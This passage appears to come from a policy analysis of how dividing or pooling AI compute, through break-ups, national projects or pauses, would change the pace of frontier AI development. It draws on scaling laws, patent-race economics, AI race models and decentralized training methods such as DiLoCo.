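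The corrected values come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). They recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, and got a different fit. They also noticed that the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers later explained that the fitting software averaged the errors when it should have summed them, so it stopped searching too early.

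The correction matters most for how a developer should spend a given budget. The old constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, and the new ones imply about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, the model they built to test their results. Chinchilla beat an earlier model, Gopher, on the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data.

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute C is roughly 6ND. With C fixed, a developer can have a bigger model or more training text. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because at that point a small shift of compute in either direction gains nothing. Combining this condition with C = 6ND makes the best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Both of the terms that a developer can reduce then shrink at the same rate:

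L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the corrected values, the exponent is 0.178, so a developer with a tenth of the compute has a reducible loss (L − E) about 1.5 times as high (10^0.178).

Cutting compute to a tenth raises the loss only slightly. Gopher and Chinchilla each took about 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The formula gives a lowest achievable loss of 1.97 for that budget and 2.05 for a tenth of it. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the right token drops from 13.9% to 12.8%.

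The factor of 1.5 is fairly robust. Raising or lowering both exponents by their standard error of 0.02 changes it very little, and the faulty original constants still give 1.4. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the method's guidance on dividing a compute budget between model size and training data holds up when its inputs are perturbed. Developers often deliberately ignore that guidance because a small model is cheaper to run for customers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. But because α and β are nearly equal, a developer who keeps any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters still gets a factor of about 1.5.

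Extrapolation is a bigger worry, because the formula was fitted mostly to runs far smaller than Chinchilla, while xAI's Grok 3 took around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 700 times as much compute as Chinchilla. The formula also assumes that developers don't run out of new text to train on.

### How many months a division costs

Suppose the largest training run grows g-fold every year, so that it uses C₀ × gᵗ FLOP after t years. Splitting each leading company's compute equally among n owners reduces the largest run to C₀ × gᵗ/n, which equals C₀ × g^(t − log n/log g). Each run size therefore arrives log n/log g years later than it would have without the split.

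The delay depends only on how fast runs grow. The exponents of the loss formula are needed to work out how much worse a smaller run is, but they don't affect the delay. The same delay would apply to any ability that rises with the compute in the largest run, whatever the shape of the curve.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. With g = 5, dividing the compute among ten owners causes a delay of 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Better methods shorten the delay because they let each owner do more with the same compute. If they triple the effect of each FLOP every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the delay is about 10 months. The threefold rate is an assumption. The third column of figures below uses the growth in the capacity of newly sold AI chips, which is slower, at 2.5 times a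 year.

| Equal owners | Runs grow 5 times a year | The same, and methods improve 3 times a year | Runs grow 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 7 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 10 months | 30 months |
| 100 | 34 months | 20 months | 60 months |

These are one-off delays, because each new owner's compute grows as fast as the old company's did. The best existing model would stay the best for about 17 months, until one of the new owners could match the training run that produced it.

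If a split also slowed the search for better methods, the delay would keep growing. For example, if methods improved twofold a year after the split instead of threefold, the delay would start at 10 months and grow by nearly two months every year.

The effect also depends on which developers are split. Breaking up only OpenAI, as Sanders proposes, would barely delay the frontier in this calculation, because Google DeepMind had almost as much compute at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the gap was equal to about three weeks of growth, and the estimates are too uncertain to be sure that OpenAI was ahead. To get the 17 months, a government would have to split every leading developer and stop anyone else from assembling a large amount of compute. The second condition would be hard to meet, because the leading developers together use only about half of the world's AI compute.

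### What pooling could gain

The same formula can be used to estimate the gain from pooling compute. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so giving it every AI chip in the world would have increased its compute by a factor of between 7 and 10. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase equals 14 to 17 months of growth, and the gain is again one-time. Everyone else would also have had to stop running AI. Pooling only the compute of the five best-resourced developers would give about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, which equals roughly nine months of growth.

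Pooling compute adds less when the industry is already more concentrated. If OpenAI and Anthropic each held 40% of the world's compute, pooling all of it would give either company only 2.5 times as much as it had alone.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, did a more detailed calculation for the kind of national programme that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. They took the peak of the Apollo programme, 0.8% of American GDP, which would be about $244 billion a year today. Their sum runs as follows:

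- The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of it goes on hardware.
- A dollar buys chips that do 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and this figure improves by 30% a year.
- All the chips work on one training run for 100 days, at 40% of their peak speed.
- The run uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed.

The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, around 300 times Grok 3. A second method, which extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American companies, gave 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho chose a headline figure between the two. They also estimated that the chips would draw about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and a government could direct it to the project.

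Berg and Ho put the project about two years ahead of schedule, but the size of the lead depends on how fast training runs would otherwise grow. An earlier Epoch AI report examined whether fourfold yearly growth could lead to a run of about this size by the end of the decade, and a 2027 run would be well ahead of that. But if runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 3's size in early 2025, they would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the second half of 2028, and the project would be less than a year ahead.

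Private spending has since overtaken the project's budget. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected AI investment for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and Epoch AI expected the world's total to approach $1 trillion on an annualised basis. Berg and Ho had already noted that $244 billion a year was about what the trend in Nvidia's American sales implied anyway. The money on its own would no longer add much, because a government that spent $244 billion in 2026 would largely have been bidding for chips that companies wanted too.

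A national project could still help by consolidating compute, because no single developer spends close to the total. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic's spending reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter. These sums are mostly rent, while the $244 billion would buy chips that last for years, so the real gap is wider than the difference between the figures. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year, which agrees with the delay formula. The rest of the gain they estimate comes largely from using every chip for a single training run, which no commercial laboratory does.

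### Final runs and experiments

Laboratories reserve most of their research compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, about $2 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference. The research figure is a guess, because the press reported an annual cost of $1 billion, with the total spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two years. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so the two are counted together as $5 billion of R&D.

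The final runs behind GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o3, the video model Sora Turbo and OpenAI's other releases of that period cost about $500 million in total, which is the basis for Denain and Wu's 9.6%. If OpenAI had been split into ten equal companies, each would have had an R&D budget of about $500 million, enough to pay for all of those runs but with nothing left for the research needed to carry them out.

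Large runs are harder than yearly spending suggests, because they also need many chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in mid-2024. OpenAI then had perhaps 200,000 H100-equivalents, if its fleet grew steadily from about 100,000 at the start of the year to nearly 400,000 at the end. A successor company with 20,000 of them would have needed two to five times as long for the same run, even if it used every chip for training and served no customers.

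A smaller laboratory can devote a larger share of its compute to final runs. Suppose a successor with a tenth of the old company's R&D compute raises that share from 9.6% to 30%. Its final runs are then about a third the size of the old company's, and the delay in run size is about nine months instead of 17. But its compute for experiments falls by a factor of 13. Whether the shift is worthwhile depends on how much the successor can learn from others.

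Together, the ten successors still have as many chips for experiments as before. If they publish their results, or the results leak, the industry may learn about as much as it did before the split. If they keep their results secret, they will run many of the same experiments ten times. The benefits of some methods also show only at large scale, and no successor could test those methods alone.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that, or about two-thirds, went to training, research and internal use. The filing doesn't separate final training runs from experiments, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's 2024 split between them is still typical.

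### Reasoning models and inference

The loss formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not apply to two other methods developers use. Since 2024 they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever worked. They also let models generate more text before answering, which uses more inference compute.

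OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 more pretraining than any of its earlier models, and many users found the result disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he thinks OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 was better, even though it had less pretraining. To continue the earlier growth in training compute, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, which You estimates would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Reinforcement learning offered similar gains for much less compute.

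Dividing compute does little to slow work on a method that needs so little of it. Epoch AI assumes that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's chips could fairly easily have managed the lower half of that range, provided it had a good enough base model. But Transformer reports that the resources needed for this later stage have grown, and that its cost is becoming comparable to that of pretraining. Once both stages need a lot of compute, a company with a tenth as much has a tenfold disadvantage in both.

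Dividing compute has little effect on the best answer a company's model can give at inference. A company with a tenth of the chips can still use as much compute as it likes on one hard problem, because a single problem takes up a tiny part of even a small fleet. But it can work on fewer problems at once, which matters a lot to a laboratory that wants thousands of AI agents to do its research.

According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, a laboratory that lost 90% of its chips would need about 18 months to regain its old capacity for running agents and about 29 months to regain its old compute.

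### Chip supply and lead times

The compute used per training run has grown about fivefold a year, while the capacity of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold. Developers closed the gap partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips and partly by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

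If training runs come to grow only as fast as chip supply, dividing compute will cause a longer delay. A tenfold split would then cause a delay of 30 months instead of 17 (last column of the earlier table). The time gained by pooling rises in the same way. A break-up in 2029 could therefore delay the frontier for much longer than the same break-up in 2025 would have, even though it would remove the same fraction of each company's chips.

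Waiting times partly favour smaller owners. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and releasing it. A laboratory that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory, at an investment of around $300 billion, takes four to five years.

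So a company a tenth the size might wait about a year less to expand, which could offset much of the 17 months. This saving would apply to data centres and power, where the wait depends on how much one owner wants to build, but not to chip factories, because ten small companies that together order as many chips as one large company put the same load on the factories.

Epoch AI expected these waits to slow the growth of compute soon, but OpenAI's spending on compute was still growing about threefold a year in 2026, so the prediction has been wrong or early so far. Money doesn't seem to be the immediate limit either, judging by Epoch AI's later study of how Anthropic finances its data centres.

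Before a very large run, engineers do a series of smaller ones to catch problems, and each has to finish before they can plan the next. Pooling chips makes each smaller run faster but doesn't reduce the number needed. Berg and Ho give the wait for these runs as a reason to doubt their own date of 2027, and suggest it may help explain why GPT-4.5 took so long.

### From loss to capability

A model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it easy or dull, so two models with nearly the same loss can differ a great deal at programming. The delay formula avoids this problem if capability depends only on effective compute, but the record of the *Epoch Capabilities Index* suggests that capability depends on other things too.

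The best scores on the index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI reports the same fivefold growth in training compute for the whole period since 2020, so much of the faster rise must have come from how developers used their compute.

At 14 points a year, a 17-month delay amounts to 20 points, the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This figure is right if all 14 points depend on large amounts of compute. Suppose that growing training runs supply only 6 of them, and that the other 8 come from methods that a company with a tenth of the compute could find and use just as well. The split then delays only the gains from training runs by 17 months, which leaves the frontier about 8.6 points, or about seven months, behind.

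## Economic and game-theoretic models: how the number of rivals changes the speed

AI progress comes partly from new methods, so its speed depends on how many laboratories look for them and how much each can spend on the search. Economists have modelled such races since the 1970s. More rivals speed up discovery in some of their models and slow it down in others, and most of the difference comes from a few assumptions.

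### A race for one discovery on a fixed budget

Suppose n laboratories split a total budget X equally and look for the same discovery, such as a training method that halves the compute a model needs. Luck decides when a laboratory succeeds, but its chance of success in any short period stays the same until someone gets there. This is its discovery rate, and it depends on the laboratory's budget:

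rate of one laboratory = a(X/n)^t

Here a is a constant and t describes how strongly the rate responds to money. If the laboratories search independently, their rates add up:

combined rate = n × a(X/n)^t = aX^t n^(1−t)

The expected wait for the first discovery is one divided by the combined rate. With four laboratories and t = 0.5, the last factor is 4^0.5 = 2, so the wait is half as long as for a single laboratory with the whole budget. With t = 1.5, the factor is 4^(−0.5) = 0.5, so the wait is twice as long as for the single laboratory. At t = 1, the number of laboratories does not affect the wait.

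When t is below 1, a single project has diminishing returns. Doubling its budget at t = 0.5 raises its discovery rate by only 41%, perhaps because its researchers try their best ideas first. When t is above 1, large projects get more out of each dollar than small ones. This could happen if a method shows its benefits only in a very large experiment. Both could be true in AI at once, since some ideas take only a few chips to test and others take thousands.

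A single value of t can't describe a threshold that only big projects pass. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) used a more flexible curve, h(x), for the discovery rate of a project with budget x. Returns may increase at first, but they diminish once the project is large enough, so the discovery rate per dollar, h(x)/x, is highest at some budget. If n laboratories split a total budget X equally, each has x = X/n and their combined rate is X × h(x)/x, so discovery comes soonest when each laboratory has the budget that maximizes h(x)/x.

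For example, let h(x) = x²/(1 + x²), where x = 1 is the most productive size, and let the total budget be enough for four projects of that size.

| Laboratories | Budget of each (1 = most productive size) | Expected wait (four laboratories = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 8.0 |

So splitting one company into four can speed up discovery, even though splitting it into 64 would slow discovery severely. The number of laboratories that makes discovery fastest also changes over time. If the most productive project size grew fivefold a year, as frontier training runs have, while total compute grew 2.5-fold, that number would halve every year. Nobody has measured how fast the most productive size grows, and it may hardly grow at all for research that needs few chips.

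In the same model, dividing a budget among laboratories can speed up the frontier but slow catch-up. Suppose a single laboratory with the whole budget would make a discovery in 12 months on average. If four laboratories split that budget equally and t = 0.5, each works at half the single laboratory's rate, and the first success comes after 6 months on average. If they keep their results secret, the second succeeds after 14 months on average, the third after 26 and the last after 50. Three of the four therefore reach the discovery later, on average, than the single laboratory would have.

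### Duplicated work

AI progress takes a long series of discoveries, many of which depend on earlier ones. If every laboratory learns of each discovery immediately, all of them can move on to the next, and the frontier advances at their combined rate. If they keep everything secret, each has to make every discovery itself. Luck largely averages out over a long series, so the frontier moves little faster than one laboratory would alone.

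With four laboratories and t = 0.5, progress is twice as fast as in the undivided company if the laboratories share everything, and roughly half as fast if they share nothing. A simple way to cover the cases in between is to replace the factor n^(1−t) with n^(d−t), where d is 1 if the laboratories duplicate nothing and 0 if they duplicate everything. Splitting a fixed budget then speeds up progress only if d is greater than t. At t = 0.5 and d = 0.25, splitting it four ways slows progress by 29%.

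This reduces the disagreement about break-ups to two numbers, how quickly returns diminish inside a laboratory and how much laboratories repeat one another's work. It also means that a policy on secrecy could reverse the effect of a policy on ownership. If a court broke up the leading companies and their successors stopped publishing, d would fall and the split would be more likely to slow progress.

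Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) allows for duplicated research across the whole economy. In its model, the flow of new ideas rises with the number of researchers raised to a power that can be less than 1. These diminishing returns apply regardless of who employs the researchers, so a merger would not automatically remove the duplication. Two teams in one company can also run the same experiment without knowing it, and a merger reduces duplication only to the extent that colleagues share more information with each other than competitors do.

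### When rivalry changes how much laboratories spend

So far the total budget has been fixed. In a market, companies decide how much to spend, and their decisions depend on their rivals. Loury's firms each pay for research at the start, and the first to make the discovery wins a prize worth V. If R is the combined discovery rate of a firm's rivals, and we ignore the lower value of money received later, the firm's expected profit is

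V × h(x)/(R + h(x)) − x

The fraction is the firm's chance of winning. With more rivals this chance falls, and the firm can't recover its payment even if it wins, so it spends less. But Loury found that the first discovery still comes sooner, because the additional firms more than make up for each firm's lower spending. This result assumes stability, meaning that when one firm raises its spending slightly, the others don't cut theirs by too much.

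A small change to the timing of the payments reverses the effect on each firm. In the model of Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reply to Loury with the same main title, firms pay continuously until somebody succeeds. If x is now spending per month, and we leave out any fixed starting cost, expected profit is

(V × h(x) − x)/(R + h(x))

When firms pay monthly, having more rivals makes each firm spend more. The race ends sooner with more rivals, so a firm that raises its monthly spending expects to pay the higher amount for a shorter time. *The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum 1989), a survey of the field, also separates the two models by when the firms pay.

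The next table shows the results of both formulas when the discovery rate equals the square root of spending. Each column is scaled so that the value for two rivals is 100.

| Rivals | Spending per firm, paid at the start | Expected wait, paid at the start | Spending per firm, paid continuously | Expected wait, paid continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 75 | 58 | 165 | 39 |
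| 10 | 36 | 33 | 202 | 14 |

Discovery speeds up in both cases, partly because the industry spends more in total. When firms pay at the start, going from two rivals to ten makes discovery three times as fast. Splitting the two firms' total spending among ten would by itself make it 2.2 times as fast, and higher total spending accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3. These models therefore describe new companies entering with their own money, rather than a court dividing a fixed number of chips.

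AI companies pay mostly upfront for data centres and continuously for salaries and short rentals. But a company that loses the race to one discovery can still use its data centre for the next, so the upfront cost should discourage AI companies less than it discourages the firms in Loury's model. The supply of chips is a more serious limit. In the short run, companies that all want to spend more mostly bid up the price of the same chips, so the combined discovery rate rises much less than the spending. Over several years, the higher price can lead chipmakers to produce more, and then rivalry does add compute.

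In both models, faster discovery isn't always a gain. Loury found that each firm spends more than would be best for society because it ignores the loss its success causes its rivals, and Lee and Wilde reached the same conclusion. The models therefore give a reason to slow some races down even when the technology is harmless.

### Leaders, followers and the inverted U

In Loury's model, the winner takes the whole prize, but in AI, several companies sell similar models at once, and open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. Gilbert (2006) surveyed economic models in which winners can't keep others out, in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that large firms are better placed to pay for innovation. More competitors usually mean a smaller market share for each, so the reward for a discovery falls and competition can reduce research.

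If a patent or secret keeps rivals from copying an innovation, a monopolist often has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Suppose a monopolist earns $50 billion a year from its current AI model and would earn $70 billion from a better one that makes the old model worthless. It would gain $20 billion a year by innovating, while a newcomer with no existing AI income would gain the full $70 billion. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect. But if the old model would still compete with the new one, the monopolist may have more reason to innovate than the newcomer, since it can keep its monopoly by innovating first.

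The speed of a race also depends on how far apart the rivals are. In some of the models Gilbert describes, firms race hard when they are close together, but a firm that falls far enough behind gives up. The leader then continues at its own speed, and new entrants don't affect it if they start too far back. In that case, computing grants for universities would put no competitive pressure on OpenAI, though the universities might still publish ideas that OpenAI could use. This prediction assumes that luck plays little part in research. In another model, by Ulrich Doraszelski, a leader with a large stock of knowledge can rely on it and spend less, while a follower spends more to catch up.

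Gilbert concludes that no prediction holds under all these conditions. The evidence he reviews modestly supports the view that large firms profit more from better production processes, because they apply each improvement to more output. A cheaper way to train or run a model is one such improvement. For new products, he finds little evidence that monopoly promotes innovation and some evidence that competition does.

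The best-known attempt to find a single pattern is *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), which studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by profit margins, with lower margins meaning more competition. As competition increased, patenting first rose and then fell, forming an upside-down U.

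Their explanation combines two effects. Firms at a similar technical level earn little when competition is intense, so they innovate to escape it. A firm that is behind has less reason to catch up if competitors will take most of the profit once it does. The first effect is stronger overall when competition is weak, because more industries then consist of evenly matched firms. As competition intensifies, more industries have a leader and a laggard, and the second effect outweighs the first.

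The curve peaks at a profit margin of about 5%. The fitted formula gives about 36% fewer patents at a margin of 10% than at the peak, and about 44% fewer at zero. Innovation can itself reduce competition, so Aghion and colleagues used privatisations, the opening of the European single market and the rulings of the British competition authority, which changed competition for reasons that had little to do with patents. The curve kept its shape. It also had this shape when they used research spending instead of patents, but the sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

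Applied to AI, the curve somewhat supports the idea that both a monopoly and a very fragmented industry would be slower than something in between. It doesn't show whether three laboratories would be faster than six, because it measures competition by profit margins, which can be lower among three companies that compete fiercely on price than among 20 that collude. British industry before 1994 also had nothing like a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If AI companies are close together technically, the first effect should be strong, which suggests that competition among the present leaders speeds them up.

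### Races in which caution costs speed

Research on AI races often concerns safety more than speed. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), models teams that can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus caution, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of caution is the probability that this AI does not cause a disaster.

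In the simplest case, all teams know one another's abilities, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The leader's level of caution then equals its lead in ability, because if it were any more cautious, the runner-up could overtake it while still taking some care. If abilities are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead among n teams is 1/(n + 1). Going from two teams to five therefore lowers the winner's average caution from one-third to one-sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

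The model does not include time, but we can treat the winning score as a rough measure of speed. It rises from one-third with two teams to two-thirds with five. Half of the increase comes from teams being less cautious, and half from the greater chance that at least one of five teams is very able.

Both figures assume that extra teams don't weaken the existing ones, but a break-up would. Suppose two companies become five with the same total resources, and ability falls in proportion, so that it now lies between 0 and 0.4. The average winning score is then 0.27, lower than the 0.33 of the original two, and the winner's average caution drops to 0.07. So having more teams can make development much less cautious even when it also makes it slower, which should worry even someone who supports a break-up because it would slow AI down.

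It is extreme to assume that teams consider losing as bad as a disaster. A team that would be fairly content to see a rival succeed safely has less reason to cut precautions, so the leader can be more careful. The model also doesn't account for ways caution could help a company, for example if customers prefer reliable systems.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players represent governments and AI companies. After the games, held between 2020 and 2024, an independent interviewer asked the three senior facilitators what patterns they had seen. The facilitators said that races usually developed between the companies, and that players who told governments how much they cared about safety often gave it low priority inside their own firms. Governments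 usually had to impose agreements to slow down, and deception was common even then.

Conflicts over Taiwan sometimes interrupted the players' supply of chips, which slowed AI progress but didn't stop it. These results are weak evidence about pace, because the game's designers decided how much research a given stock of chips would allow. The players' behavior toward one another is more informative. They tried to accumulate researchers, compute and data for themselves, and several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so even an intense race did not always produce a single winner.

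### One Western project or several

The commission that advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project" for AI assumed that concentrating resources would speed up development. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined a stronger version of this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They imagine a single project that does all the pretraining in the West, by which they mostly mean the United States. The government would merge the existing projects or shut down all but the leader.

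Pooling the compute would speed the project up, but Hadshar and Davidson list several effects that could cancel the gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic. Fewer independent projects could mean fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. They don't estimate the size of these effects or conclude whether American development would be faster or slower overall.

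China might also merge its own projects and speed up, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. The Western project could then be faster than today's companies and still have a smaller lead over China. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* adds that the first country to build AGI would show other countries that it can be done and give them a reason to hurry. The American atomic bomb had this effect on the Soviet Union.

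Forethought also describes how going faster now could allow a slowdown later. If the merged project gains a year on China, it can spend that year on safety work when AI becomes dangerous. This works only if the government uses the lead that way, and stopping a project that the public funded to beat China may be politically difficult. Theft could also shrink the lead. One project should be easier to protect than several, but Chinese intelligence services would have a stronger motive to break into it.

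Some readers thought the essay was too favorable to consolidation. One pointed out that a laboratory's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing training run. A badly managed project could therefore make less progress than a well-managed one with a tenth of the budget. When several companies compete, the world can benefit from the best-managed one, whereas a single project depends on its own managers. This reader thought a merger was more likely to slow AI down than speed it up.

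The authors replied that the essay already mentioned bureaucracy and lost innovation, but they tentatively agreed with the conclusion. They said they might change their minds if a central project would have much more compute than any single company. Berg and Ho estimate that it would have four or five times as much. If a laboratory's discovery rate rises with the square root of its compute, four times the compute doubles the rate. A merged project would then be slower than the best existing company only if it used its compute less than half as well. That would take very bad management, though it is possible in a large government programme.

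This comparison is a little unfair to the separate companies because it sets the merged project against only one of them. If all the companies learn from one another, then at t = 0.5 four equal companies with full sharing together make discoveries twice as fast as the merged project. So the merged project would have the advantage in very large training runs and under heavy secrecy, while the separate companies would be better at finding cheap methods that soon leak.

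Another reader agreed that consolidation would slow progress a great deal but thought the slowdown was the best argument for consolidating. He gave the example of nuclear fusion, where, in his account, researchers learned quickly from many small devices in the 1960s, until supporters of one large design won most of the public money and progress almost stopped. Others objected that fusion needed better magnets and materials, and that the field may have concentrated because the problem was hard. Hadshar and Davidson didn't want a slowdown caused by incompetence, since an incompetent project would also be bad at safety.

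Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give a few people too much power. They also don't think a single project is inevitable. Training costs push small developers out, but if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. In the later discussion, one of them thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

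One of their suggestions for stopping the leading project from getting too far ahead is to make it sell other developers the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier calculation with improving methods, this rule would limit the leader's advantage to about ten months. Catch-up pace would rise even though the leader kept all its chips. Frontier pace could rise or fall, because the leader would earn less from each advance but would have closer rivals to escape from.

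### When one company stops

These models also apply to a pause, such as Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. The effect of such a decision on the frontier depends mostly on the other companies.

Suppose five equal laboratories share their discoveries and one stops for six months. If the other four carry on as before, the combined rate falls by a fifth, and the industry loses a little over five weeks of progress. If all five stop, it loses the full six months. If progress depends instead on the largest training run, a pause by the leading company alone delays the frontier only until the runner-up catches up. As with a break-up of OpenAI alone, that delay could be only weeks, however long the pause lasted.

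The other companies may change their spending when the fifth pauses. If they treat it as gone, the two patent-race models give different predictions for the square-root example. If companies pay at the start, each remaining company spends about 17% more, and discovery slows by 13% instead of the 20% expected with unchanged spending. If they pay continuously, each spends about 7% less, and discovery slows by 23%. A pause that everyone expects to end soon should change spending by less than this.

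In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader stays ahead only if caution slows it by no more than the size of its lead. This fits Amodei's request for an agreement among companies, because a company with close rivals can't pause for long on its own without falling behind. It fits less well with Anthropic delaying an AI model before any such agreement existed. Anthropic may have thought its lead was large enough, or it may care less about being overtaken than the teams in the simplest version of the model.

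Anthropic's delay alone can't show which patent-race model is more accurate. OpenAI's spending on compute was already growing so fast that a 7% or 17% change in response to a rival's pause would be very hard to detect.

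## Training experiments: one model trained on scattered machines

If a court divided a company's chips among ten owners, those owners could still try to train one large model together. Thousands of people who each lend a graphics card over the internet could try the same. Whether such scattered training works depends largely on how much data the machines have to send one another.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

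Developers usually train several identical copies of a large model in parallel, each on its own group of chips. At every step, each group processes different text and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. The groups average their gradients and all make the same update. No group can start the next step until it receives the average.

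The gradient contains one number for each of the model's parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, the gradient takes up about 2.7 terabytes at 32 bits per number. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that sending and receiving one update for such a model would take eight days over home connections, which upload about 60 megabits a second. The whole run, with about 235,000 updates, would take 5,000 years.

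Distance causes delays even on a fast line. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil explains that every connection along the route adds a fixed delay, and that data in optical fibre moves at only two-thirds of the speed of light. A short delay does little harm if chips exchange updates once an hour, but in ordinary training they do so several times a second.

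### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) is a training method from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each group of machines train alone for hundreds of steps before it exchanges anything. One round goes as follows:

1. Each of k workers starts with the same parameters, θ. A worker can be one machine or a whole data centre.
2. Each worker trains on its own share of the text for H steps. It uses an ordinary optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters, and ends with its own version, θᵢ.
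3. The workers average how far they have moved: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
4. An outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ. Every worker receives the new θ and starts the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and four workers end the round with 0.90, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.88. Then Δ is 0.08. The simplest outer optimiser would subtract Δ and get 0.92, the average of the four. DiLoCo's outer optimiser adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has been falling for several rounds falls further. Douillard and colleagues got much better results with momentum than with plain averaging.

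With H = 500, the workers exchange data 500 times less often. Developers can also shrink each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo that splits each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072. Each machine keeps most of what it left out and adds it to its next update.

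The table shows how much one worker would send for a model with 10 billion parameters.

| Method | Size of one exchange | Steps between exchanges | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 32-bit numbers | 40 GB | 1 | 40 GB |
| DiLoCo, 32-bit numbers | 40 GB | 100 | 0.4 GB |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit numbers | 10 GB | 100 | 0.1 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 0.27 GB | 30 | 0.009 GB |

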